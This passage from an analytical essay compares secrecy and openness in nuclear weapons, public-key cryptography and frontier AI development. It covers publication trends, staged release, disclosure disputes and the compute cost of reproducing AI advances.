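The evidence for delay is therefore stronger than the evidence for loss. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article in the CIA's journal, Dennis similarly expects a programme without tacit knowledge to fail more often at first, cost more and take longer, but probably not to stop. Other governments can use the extra years to discover the programme and respond.

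### Why so few countries have the bomb

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. Aliprandini and Goodwin (2024) put today's number at nine or more. Secrecy may have helped keep the number down, but other factors did too.

The scarcity of material probably did the most to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Every well-documented programme had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which usually cost far more than designing the weapon. At the peak of construction, 45,000 people were building the American reactors at Hanford. Such plants are hard to hide, and an enemy can destroy them. Iraq began work in the mid-1970s, lost its reactor to an Israeli air raid in 1981, and still had no bomb when inspectors dismantled the programme in 1991.

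Know-how was a separate obstacle. Iraq bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies, but MacKenzie reports that a lack of skilled people still held it back. Pakistan is a clearer example. Dennis cites, with some caution, news reports that China gave Pakistan the blueprints of a bomb in 1982, along with enough enriched uranium for two. He judges that this hardly sped up Pakistan's programme, whose staff still had to learn how to build the bomb.

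Some governments could have built a bomb and chose not to. According to the Wilson Center, American intelligence analysts once thought West Germany and even Sweden were likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but neither did. South Africa built weapons and later gave them up, a decision that neither secrecy nor a shortage of uranium explains.

The effect of treaties is the hardest to isolate. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and admit inspectors to their nuclear plants. The treaty works largely by controlling nuclear material and making it more attractive to go without weapons. But governments that don't want a bomb sign easily, so the number of members that comply doesn't show how many the treaty restrained.

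Secrecy about designs therefore played a fairly small part. It delayed the Soviet Union by perhaps a year or two, and might have delayed it longer if the secrets had not leaked. By 1967, three physicists were able to work out a basic design from public sources. Secrecy may have done more to stop small groups, but their failures leave no record. It would also matter much more if plutonium were for sale, since a buyer would then lack only the know-how. The National Security Archive calls access to material the most significant barrier but still thinks that design information deserves special protection.

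### A method found twice

Cryptography had no equivalent of plutonium. Until the 1970s two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, for example by sending a courier. Public-key cryptography removes the courier. In one version, called key exchange, Alice and Bob openly agree on two numbers, say 11 and 2. Alice secretly picks 3, divides $2^3$ by 11 and sends the remainder, 8. Bob secretly picks 4 and does the same with $2^4$, which gives 5. Each then raises the number received to the power of their own secret:

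$$5^3 \bmod 11 = 4 = 8^4 \bmod 11$$

Both now have 4, which neither sent. An eavesdropper who saw 11, 2, 8 and 5 could easily work backwards by trying every power. With a suitable prime hundreds of digits long in place of 11, no published method lets an ordinary computer do this in a useful time.

Staff at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, were the first to develop public-key cryptography. O'Reilly dates their internal reports to 1970, 1973 and 1974. In the first, James Ellis argued that encryption was possible without a shared secret. Clifford Cocks presented a working scheme in the second, and Malcolm Williamson described key exchange in the third. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University knew nothing of this work when they published key exchange in 1976. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology announced RSA, which closely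 resembles Cocks's scheme.

GCHQ kept the general idea secret for six years, and each of the two working methods for less time. It did not reveal that it had been first until December 1997, a month after Ellis died. Diffie accepted the British claim, according to Times Higher Education's *Going to war over prime numbers*. Years earlier he had asked Ellis about the work, and *So who invented public key encryption?* (2019) gives Ellis's reply: "you people made much more of it than we did." The academics' version became the basis of an open field of research, and eventually of online banking and shopping. Secrecy delayed these developments by a few years at most, and it is hard to see what Britain gained from it.

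People know of this case, like those on Ogburn and Thomas's list, because someone else made the same discovery. If GCHQ found another method that nobody else has found since, that method is presumably still secret.

### Trying to hold back papers and products

The American government tried to slow the academics down. In 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), GCHQ's American counterpart, warned the main professional body for electrical engineers in a letter that publishing work on encryption could break arms export rules. The letter alarmed researchers and drew press coverage. The agency's director considered asking Congress for new powers, concluded that Congress would not grant them, and settled for a voluntary scheme in which researchers sent papers to the agency before publication. The scheme lasted about ten years, until the field and its commercial uses had grown too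 large for it. The NSA kept some influence by other means, such as reviewing research grants and pressing for shorter keys in a national encryption standard.

Controls on products lasted longer. For much of the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a weapon for export purposes. American companies therefore sold foreign customers software with 40-bit keys while customers at home could have 128 bits. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys that an attacker must try, so the domestic version had

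$$2^{128-40} = 2^{88} \approx 3 \times 10^{26}$$

times as many. Foreigners who really wanted strong encryption could still get it. PGP, a free program that the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and brought no charges. Software companies complained that they were losing sales to foreign competitors, and in 2000 the government lifted most of the restrictions.

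The export rules had a perverse effect on who had strong encryption. Ordinary customers abroad used the weak version that came with their browser, while careful criminals and foreign governments could download PGP or write their own software from published papers.

### Which history AI resembles

| | Atomic bombs | Public-key cryptography | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical input | Plutonium or enriched uranium | Any computer | Thousands of advanced chips to train a model, far fewer to run it |
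| Outsiders able to succeed alone | A few governments | A handful of academics | A few companies at the frontier, many groups below it |
| Commercial demand | None for the weapon | Strong, from banks and software companies | Very strong |
| Cost of a second copy | More plutonium | Almost nothing | Almost nothing, for anyone with the weights |

AI arguably resembles the bomb, because frontier training needs a conspicuous data centre, experienced staff and chips that few companies can make. Governments already restrict the sale of advanced chips, much as Groves bought up uranium. If so, a country or group without the hardware will stay behind however many papers it reads. But in the nuclear case, scarce material held countries back for decades, compared with a year or two for secret designs. The comparison therefore supports controlling compute, but it is a rather weak argument for withholding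 papers.

One reason to compare AI with cryptography is that a new training method, like key exchange, can be a few lines of mathematics. Plenty of people outside the leading companies can understand such a method and test it on a small scale. Because customers want the products, companies also have every reason to build them and resist controls. Rediscovery may be quick as well, since OpenAI and Anthropic found their cryptographic weaknesses separately. If the comparison holds, a good method stays secret for a few years at best, and nobody else can use it in the meantime.

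Each comparison fits part of AI. Frontier training has a physical bottleneck, as building a bomb does, but AI's is harder to control. Chips are ordinary commercial goods, and better methods keep reducing the number needed for a given result, whereas no new method will let a country build a bomb without plutonium or enriched uranium. Small models and published methods are much more like cryptography.

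Neither nuclear weapons nor cryptography has a good equivalent for a trained model's weights. Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of a bomb, but the Soviets then needed four years and a new industry to make one. A spy who copied a frontier model's weights would hand over the finished product.

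## What AI developers publish and what they withhold

When a developer posts its model's weights, anyone can get them without stealing them. OpenAI's release of GPT-2 was an early test of whether a field that routinely posted weights could withhold something.

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published a paper on GPT-2, along with some of the code and a small version of the model. It then released larger versions one at a time, an approach called staged release. By August it had released the second-largest version, with 774 million parameters, but not the largest, with 1.5 billion.

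The plan could work only if everyone else who could build the model also waited, and many people could build it. Shevlane puts the computing cost at $25,000 to $50,000. The training text came from public web pages, and a team at Google's cloud business was giving free computing to people who wanted to try.

In May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI announced Grover, a similar model that specialised in writing fake news articles. They had built it to train a detector for such articles. The team held back the largest version, partly to avoid upsetting colleagues, but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, vetted them by searching their names on Google. He thought keeping such models from researchers was the greater danger, because nobody could then prepare a defence.

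In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had rebuilt GPT-2 and would post it unless someone changed his mind. It had taken him about 200 hours, and he said that OpenAI's published code was "basically 80% of what you need". OpenAI's head of policy told him how propagandists might use the model, but Leahy still planned to post it. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe, made a different argument. The researcher said that GPT-2 itself was probably fairly harmless, but that more dangerous models would come and the field needed to get used to letting developers take their time. Leahy agreed at once and kept his model private, though it turned out to be much weaker than GPT-2.

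The two Brown students posted their full-sized version in August. They had emailed some of GPT-2's authors for technical advice, got no reply, and did not consult OpenAI's policy staff. In September a team at the software company Salesforce posted a slightly larger model that users could steer more easily. The Grover team then released its largest model too, on the grounds that similar ones were already available. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 in November.

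Shevlane calls the staged release a partial success. He estimates it kept a model of this quality from malicious users for about four to seven months, and several groups waited for OpenAI. He also thinks a large scientific field is badly suited to this kind of restraint. The 2020 meeting of ICML, a leading conference, accepted more than 1,000 papers from nearly 500 organisations. Over half of the papers came purely from universities, which have little power to stop their staff from publishing.

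Leahy's case suggests that individuals can be persuaded, but OpenAI would have had to find and persuade everyone who could replicate the model. The Brown students were enough to end the delay. If the model had been more expensive, OpenAI would have had fewer people to persuade.

### Why companies kept publishing their methods

GPT-3, which OpenAI announced in 2020, was far more expensive than GPT-2 and had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many. OpenAI kept the weights private and offered hosted access instead. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced Gopher, an even larger model, in December 2021 and did not release its weights either. Yet both companies published long papers describing their model's design and many of the training settings.

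Those settings, such as how far to adjust the model's weights at each training step, are valuable because finding good ones means paying for trial runs. EleutherAI, a volunteer group that wanted to replicate GPT-3, took its settings from GPT-3's because it could not afford its own search. The group then worked for more than a year on the training code, which OpenAI had not released.

Companies most likely give away such details to help with hiring. Researchers build their reputations on published work, and other researchers are more impressed by a result they can check. A company that forbids its staff to publish risks losing them to one that allows it. The field also expected papers to be reproducible, and few companies wanted to be the first to break that norm.

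Companies can also have a commercial interest in openness, though usually about things they don't sell. The chip-maker NVIDIA published the code for its Megatron language model, which helps people train models on NVIDIA's chips. It withheld the weights, which would have let some of those people avoid training a model. Other developers released weights to protest against restricted access. When Meta shared its GPT-3-sized model OPT in 2022, it complained that the restrictions were keeping researchers from studying how such models work and from reducing their biases.

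As AI models became more valuable, the reasons for secrecy grew stronger. A detailed paper helps rivals, and a demonstration of what a model can do may attract regulators. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. That October, in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), the researcher Rishi Bommasani said that companies were becoming less transparent and used OpenAI as his example.

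### What companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by Bommasani's group, scores large AI developers on 100 points of disclosure. The researchers contacted 23 companies and scored 13. The average score was 40, which Stanford (2025) describes as a significant decline from the year before. Part of the decline may come from changes to the index. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several questions harder and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time.

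Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model. Google published its Gemini 2.5 report so late that British lawmakers asked whether the company had broken a public commitment. Companies across the industry disclosed little about training data, training compute or how people use their models. But AI21 Labs, a smaller developer, rose from second-to-last in transparency in 2023 to near the top two years later.

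The table shows what outsiders could get for some of the models in that assessment, with conference papers for comparison.

| Developer and model | Method | Training data | Training code | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, Anthropic Claude 4 | In outline | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Google Gemini 2.5 | In outline, and late | Withheld | Withheld | Withheld |
| Meta Llama 4 | No technical report | Withheld | Withheld | Open |
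| DeepSeek-R1 | Detailed paper with gaps | Withheld | Partly withheld | Open |
| Alibaba Qwen 3 | Technical report | Withheld | Withheld | Open |
| Papers at five AI conferences, 2024 | In the paper | Open in 91% of papers | Open in 69% | Not counted |

The best-documented tightening of publication rules took place at Google DeepMind. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design that nearly all large language models now use, including those of Google's competitors. By April 2025, DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several staff members that a paper was worth publishing. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher as saying, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now."

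DeepMind also held back a paper showing that its Gemini model did worse than OpenAI's GPT-4, and another on a security flaw in OpenAI's products, according to ZDNet Korea. Neither paper would have revealed how to build better models. The Gemini paper would have embarrassed Google, and staff worried that the security paper would look like retaliation. DeepMind replied that it still publishes hundreds of papers and that it warns affected companies before publishing security flaws. Some researchers reportedly left over the restrictions, as one would expect if companies publish partly to attract staff.

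These accounts all go back to a single *Financial Times* story. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) notes that the newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, so the embargo is fairly well supported. The number of papers it affected is harder to establish. Insiders told the newspaper that publishing on generative AI had become practically impossible. DeepMind's hundreds of papers do not refute that, since most could be about other topics.

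When rivals can follow a breakthrough within months, as they did with reasoning models, a six-month embargo can cover much of the period in which a paper would have helped them.

Companies also change their minds about releasing weights. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models, arguing that outside scrutiny would make them safer and that outside developers would improve them. Epoch AI reports that by April 2026 Meta had discussed keeping its largest Llama 4 model closed, and its next generation was expected to be closed too. Meta then said it would "eventually" offer open versions. Alibaba, whose Qwen models are among the most popular open ones, also showed signs of moving away from open releases. The Chinese search company Baidu moved towards openness, releasing the weights of its ERNIE 4.5 model and citing DeepSeek's success.

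Commercial position explains these reversals at least as well as a split between Chinese openness and American secrecy does. A company whose model is behind the leaders will struggle to charge much for it, but can win users and goodwill by giving it away. If the company catches up, giving its model away means forgoing more revenue. The supply of strong open weights therefore depends on a handful of companies continuing to benefit from releasing them.

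### Academic papers became more open

While companies disclosed less, conference papers became more open. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used language models to examine all 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences between 2014 and 2024, and checked a sample by hand. Among papers that reported experiments, the share with both open code and open data rose from 11% to 64%.

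Conferences are responsible for only part of the increase in papers with open code. NeurIPS introduced the first checklist of what authors should disclose in 2019. The share of papers with open code had already been rising by about 4 percentage points a year, and it rose by about 6 points a year afterwards.

The team also estimates how much of this research another group could reproduce. An earlier study had reproduced 86% of papers with open code and data, and 33% of papers with open data alone. In 2024, 64% of papers had both and another 27% had only the data, so the estimate is

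$$0.64 \times 0.86 + 0.27 \times 0.33 \approx 0.64$$

compared with 0.28 for 2014. The trend is probably real, but the level is very uncertain, because the 86% comes from six papers out of seven. The AI agents that Salunkhe and colleagues tested did far worse, even with the code, data and weights.

These percentages are also consistent with the account of DeepMind, because they cover only published papers, not those under embargo. The field can therefore share a growing proportion of what it publishes even if its richest laboratories are publishing less of what they know.

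### OpenAI publishes its loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI disclosed figures that, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, leading developers usually guard as trade secrets. They describe how well its models perform after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a huge body of text. If the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p_i$ at each of $N$ places in a test text, its loss is

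$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i$$

and a lower figure is better. Raising $e$ to this power gives the perplexity, which can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. OpenAI tests its models on some of its own code that they have not seen in training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, equivalent to 2.7 choices, and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76, or 2.1 choices, began to solve important open problems in mathematics.

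OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the figures it publishes give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. Pachocki published them because he wants developers to agree not to train models beyond a certain loss until they have better ways to understand and monitor what AI systems do. It would be hard for developers to agree on such a limit if they kept their loss measurements secret.

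Competitors learned that pretraining still brought large gains, with a steep improvement in 2026, and roughly which abilities appeared at each level of loss. That would help a rival decide whether to pay for a bigger pretraining run. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason. The essay reports that OpenAI lowered the loss but does not explain how.

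The measure has weaknesses as a common standard. Developers train on different data and split text into tokens differently, and Pachocki concedes that reasoning makes a model far more capable without lowering its loss. Microsoft AI supported the proposal and disclosed a figure of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, measured on the same test data, according to HeadTopics (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft AI's chief nevertheless warned that scores from different laboratories are not directly comparable. Microsoft AI's voluntary reply is a modest start, but it shows that one developer's disclosure can prompt another's, as Pachocki hoped.

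### Anthropic and OpenAI withhold an attack

Two weeks later, on 5 December, OpenAI made a different choice when it and Anthropic issued their joint statement on cryptography. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose and when. They withheld the methods and exact dates of the discoveries, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. They also said they were strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

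Even this short statement contains clues. The flaws are in the mathematics, so an attacker need not look for mistakes in particular programs. The statement also narrows the search by ruling out flaws in the newer American standards that should resist quantum computers, and any connection to Anthropic's published papers on lattice cryptography, the branch of mathematics behind some of those standards. The most useful clue is probably that two companies' models had found weaknesses at all, since other developers can infer that their own models might too.

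The companies could not have warned anyone without giving some clues about the attack. They wanted organisations to move to the newer standards quickly, and few would hurry without a reason. Those standards were already public, and a bank can adopt them without knowing how to break its old cryptography. An attacker does need the method, so it made sense to publish the advice and keep the attack secret. Because of the secrecy, outside cryptographers cannot check how serious the weaknesses are or look for related ones.

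The statement defends continued research as well as secrecy. According to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), *The New York Times* reported that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to suspend their work on cryptography. They answered in effect that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. That may well be true of the best-equipped adversaries, but the companies must think that secrecy delays someone, because withholding the methods would have little point if everyone could rediscover them equally easily.

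### Does openness speed up the field?

Openness spares researchers from repeating one another's work, which should speed up progress. It also changes what they gain by working fast, and that can slow progress down.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) distinguishes openness about source code, scientific results, data, capabilities, safety techniques and a developer's goals. He expects most openness to do good in the short term, since more people get to use the technology. He worries about the period when developers are close to very advanced AI. If the leader has shared its code and science, rivals will be close behind, and the leader may be unable to stop for a safety test without losing its position. In a close enough race, a developer cannot win if it adopts any safety measure that takes time or reduces performance. Sharing safety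 techniques does not have this drawback, and Bostrom thinks it is plausibly good in both the short and the long term.

The most direct measurement of how openness affects the speed of progress comes from programming contests. In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) study 19 contests in which entrants wrote programs for problems that have no known fast and exact solution. In the earlier contests, everyone could see the best program so far and build on it, but in later ones the organisers hid all programs for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many new records as hidden phases of the same length.

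Yin and Wang explain this by treating a program as a collection of parts. An entrant can start afresh, which rarely beats the record, or improve one part of the best program, which succeeds more often. When the best program was hidden, only its author could improve it, so secrecy slowed the contest and favoured whoever was already ahead. In separate data-science contests with hidden solutions, record holders kept breaking records at a nearly constant rate. For everyone else, the chance that an attempt would set a record fell roughly as $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of attempts so far, so it was about a tenth as high at the thousandth attempt as at the hundredth.

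There are reasons not to carry the 2.3 straight over to AI development:

- A record counts the same whether it improves the best score greatly or barely. Open contests may simply produce more small improvements.
- In the contests with both phases, the open phase always came second, when entrants had two days of hidden work to combine.
- Copying a contest program and changing a line costs almost nothing, but testing a change to a frontier model can take a great deal of compute.
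- The organisers decided when to reveal the programs. A company that expects rivals to copy its discovery may not pay for the research.

The last of these is the subject of Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. In Gan's model several companies each decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable. A faster company gets its money sooner and has a better chance of winning a commercial prize. But speed leaves less time for safety research, and a catastrophe at one company would wipe out the gains of all of them. Let $V$ be the amount by which one more month of delay would reduce the danger. In the model's main case $V$ is larger the faster the companies go, and they speed up until

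$$V = Nr + \kappa(N-1)\pi$$

Here $N$ is the number of companies, $r$ is the monthly cost of waiting for money, $\pi$ is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, and $\kappa$ is how strongly a month's lead improves a company's odds. With Gan's figures of $N = 3$, $r = 0.25\%$, $\kappa = 0.075$ and $\pi = 0.5$, the right-hand side is about 8.3%. Companies that had to follow one common rule would slow down until $V = r$, or 0.25%. Racing companies take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under the common rule.

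Now suppose that every company publishes each finding immediately. Extra research by one company then moves all of them forward, so it cannot improve that company's odds, and the term with the prize disappears. The factor $N$ also disappears, because each company now counts a third of both the benefit of its own speed and the danger it adds, whereas a racing company counts the full benefit but only a third of the danger. This leaves $V = r$, the same as under the common rule. With openness, no company has a reason to hurry, so development slows to 69 months.

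The exact numbers deserve little weight. The 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose $\kappa$ so that racing companies would spend half their compute on research. At the slower pace they would spend 0.06%, which is hard to imagine a real company doing. If extra time produced no extra safety knowledge, neither the common rule nor openness would slow anyone down. The reasoning about incentives does not depend on these figures, but it does require sharing to be immediate and complete.

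The two studies disagree because each leaves out what the other measures. The contest rules forced entrants to share, so the results cannot show whether people would put in less effort if they expected to be copied. Gan's equations leave out any benefit from pooling research, so three companies that share everything advance no faster than one company working alone with the same share of its compute.

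Combining them gives a rough idea of which effect would win. In Gan's model the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute spent on it. If sharing made research 2.3 times as productive, companies would have to cut their research compute by a factor of more than

$$2.3^2 \approx 5.3$$

before openness slowed the field at all. That means going from 50% of their compute to less than about 9.5%. If openness persuaded them only to halve their research, the 18 months would shrink to about 13. So openness slows the field only if it removes most of the incentive to race, and partial openness probably won't.

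Partial openness could even intensify the race, as Bostrom feared. In Gan's formula for the race, an extra month's lead raises a company's chance of winning, $p$, by about $\kappa p(1-p)$. With two companies, the gain is $0.25\kappa$ if they are level but only $0.09\kappa$ if one already has a 90% chance. If companies publish enough to bring rivals level but keep their latest findings private, every company has more reason to hurry.

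Real publication is much closer to this than to Gan's ideal. Gan notes that companies publish late and withhold some research, and that published findings also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out. If DeepMind's six-month embargo gave the company a full six-month lead, its odds against each rival would rise by a factor of $e^{0.075 \times 6}$, or about 1.6.

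## What it costs to reproduce an AI advance

A rival that cannot obtain a company's method may still be able to pay to find it again. Reproduction cost is what this second developer must spend to match the existing result. For an AI model the bill has four main items:

- the final training run, which produces the finished model
- the experiments that come before it, including the ones that fail
- the staff
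- the data.

People who quote a price for a model often mean only the final training run and leave out the experiments that came before it. A rival with a good paper can skip some of those experiments, but the final run costs the same unless the paper also explains how to make it cheaper.

### Imitation costs in other industries

Economists had long discussed the cost of imitation before anyone measured it. Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner (1981), in *Imitation Costs and Patents*, collected figures for 48 new products from major chemical, drug, electronics and machinery firms in the American Northeast. They counted everything a legal imitator had to pay for, from research to building a plant and starting to sell. Thirty-four of the products already had imitators, and the innovating firm estimated the cost for the other 14.

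Imitation cost 65% as much as the original work on average, but for about half of the products it cost either less than 40% or more than 90%. In Mansfield's later account, firms estimated that a patent typically raised the cost of imitation by only 11%, though the figure was about 30% for prescription drugs. For two unpatented products, a patent would have made imitation cheaper, because the firm would have had to disclose what it was keeping secret. Competitors imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

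These costs include factories, so there is no reason to expect the same 65% in AI. The imitators were also established firms in the same business, and outsiders would presumably have paid more.

### Most research compute goes on experiments

AI companies rarely say how they divide their compute, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed some figures when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these figures with an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

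| Company | Period of spending | Compute for research and development | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that the companies never released. In principle a follower could avoid much of this. Suppose that a tenth of the leader's research compute goes on final runs, and that a follower can skip a share $s$ of everything else. It then pays

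$$0.1 + 0.9(1-s)$$

of the leader's bill. Skipping 39% of the other work would bring the bill down to Mansfield's average of 65%, and skipping 90% would bring it down to 19%.

MiniMax and Z.ai were both well behind the leaders, yet both used most of their research compute on something other than final runs. Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share to final runs than OpenAI did. MiniMax did, but Z.ai didn't. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the video models, its share is about 12%. Three companies are too few to settle the matter, and some of the followers' experiments were probably attempts at something new. But the figures don't support the idea that a follower can read what the leader found and go straight to a final run.

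Staff usually cost less than compute. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that compute made up 57% to 70% of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai, including the compute used to serve customers. Followers may also pay less for each researcher. Epoch AI estimates that a junior research scientist earns roughly $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

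### What it took to match GPT-3

Meta's attempt to match GPT-3 is the best-documented early case of a developer paying to reproduce a large language model. Meta announced its model, OPT, two years after OpenAI announced GPT-3. The figures below are rough estimates, and the total cost of GPT-3 could plausibly be anywhere from $15 million to $130 million.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | OPT (2022) |
|---|---|---|
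| Compute for the final run | $12 million | $1.7 million |
| All compute, including experiments | $49 million | $6 million |
| Core team | 25 people | 11 people |
| Length of the project | 92 days | 78 days |

Meta's final run was about seven times cheaper than OpenAI's, mostly because of better chips. OpenAI had used NVIDIA's V100, and Meta used its successor, the A100, which could do up to six times as much training for a similar rental price. Meta could also use free training software such as NVIDIA's Megatron. But if the estimates are right, nearly three-quarters of Meta's compute went to things other than the final run, even though Meta had OpenAI's paper to work from.

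In March 2022 DeepMind published a finding that made the job cheaper again. Developers had been building models that were too large and training them on too little text. The compute for a training run is roughly

$$C = 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens of text. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, which gives about $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ operations. By DeepMind's formula, 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens would do as well with about $1.05 \times 10^{23}$. A few pages of published research had cut the necessary compute to a third. They had also raised the amount of text fourfold, so a developer without a large dataset gained less.

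More skilled teams can reproduce an advance for less money. In 2022 a leading laboratory could probably have matched GPT-3 with about $2 million of compute in total. Four people with a couple of years' experience with large models would have needed about $10 million, because they would have wasted more runs, left their chips idle for longer and paid more to rent them.

By September 2022 at least ten models of GPT-3's class existed, and probably all of them came from well-funded AI companies or from groups working with one. EleutherAI had managed a 20-billion-parameter model with about a third of GPT-3's compute. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had been public for more than two years, so mostly the price of compute kept universities and hobbyists from building a model of that class.

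### Cheaper training helps followers and leaders

The chips and methods that helped Meta were available to OpenAI too. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, built a simple model of what follows. A developer invests $i$ dollars. Hardware turns the money into $f_h(i)$ computing operations, and the training method turns those operations into performance:

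$$p = f_a(f_h(i))$$

Chips get cheaper and methods improve over time, which Pilz and colleagues say has two effects. A given level of performance costs less, so more developers can reach it (the access effect). A given budget also buys higher performance, so the richest developers reach levels that nobody had reached before (the performance effect).

The cost of reproducing an AI advance can fall very fast. The computing power per dollar of machine learning chips has doubled about every two years, a 1.4-fold gain each year. Better methods halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months, a 2.5-fold gain each year. Together, these gains make training about 3.6 times cheaper each year. The price of training one standard image classifier fell at a similar rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

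As an illustration, suppose a company spends $100 million on a training run that gives its model some new ability, and that such a run becomes three times cheaper each year. A developer with $10 million can afford it after

$$\frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1 \text{ years}$$

The leader's position improves over the same period, even if its budget never rises. The last column shows the leader's effective compute, which is its compute multiplied by the gains in efficiency.

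| Developer's budget | Wait until it can afford the ability | Leader's effective compute by then |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | None | 1 times the original run |
| $10 million | 2.1 years | 10 times |
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 100 times |

Leaders also raise their budgets. If the leader's budget doubles every year, the developer with $10 million still reaches the original ability after 2.1 years, but it waits longer for each later one. For an ability that the leader first reaches $n$ years from now, the wait is about $2.1 + 0.63n$ years, so the developer reaches an ability from year three about four years after the leader does.

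Secrecy lengthens a follower's wait. In the basic model, everyone gets the same improvements at the same time, but Pilz and colleagues then drop this assumption because frontier companies increasingly keep their methods to themselves. A follower that learned no new methods and found none of its own would benefit only from cheaper chips. If computing power per dollar grew 1.4-fold a year, it would wait about 6.6 years for the $100 million ability. On these assumptions, perfect secrecy about methods roughly triples the wait. Companies' actual secrecy is leaky and adds less. None of this applies to a developer that downloads the leader's weights instead of training its own model.

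### Compute against secret methods

How much do companies gain from methods that only they know? Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for an answer in 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They took each model's score $y$ on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, and fitted the equation

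$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon$$

Here $c$ is training compute, $\delta_t$ is what all developers had gained by period $t$, $\nu_j$ is developer $j$'s lasting advantage, and $\varepsilon$ is the remainder specific to one model.

The equation makes it possible to express every advantage as an amount of compute. A tenfold increase in compute raised the left-hand side by 0.79. Models from the last period stood 0.69 higher than models from the first with the same compute, which is worth a factor of

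$$10^{0.69/0.79} \approx 7.5$$

Progress shared across the whole field made training 7.5 times more efficient in about two years. Differences between companies were larger, and small developers would have needed about 61 times as much compute to match the most efficient developer. Efficiency also varied widely within companies. After allowing for developer and date, a model near the top of the range used its compute 41 times more efficiently than one near the bottom. Some of this variation is probably due to specialisation, but it also suggests that a company's methods don't work equally well every time.

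At the frontier, compute mattered more than all of this. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of performance there to compute. The best model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, scored 30% after an adjustment for guessing, and the best of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, scored 85%. GPT-4.5 was trained with almost 5,000 times as much compute, which was enough on its own to account for the whole rise.

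Below the frontier, methods mattered much more. Among the major developers, the compute needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold, with shared progress and company-specific methods contributing about equally. When smaller developers are included, the drop was almost 8,000-fold. Some of these savings are smaller than they look, because the formula counts only the small model's own training, and part of a company's advantage may come from having a large model to teach the small one.

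The data have several limits:

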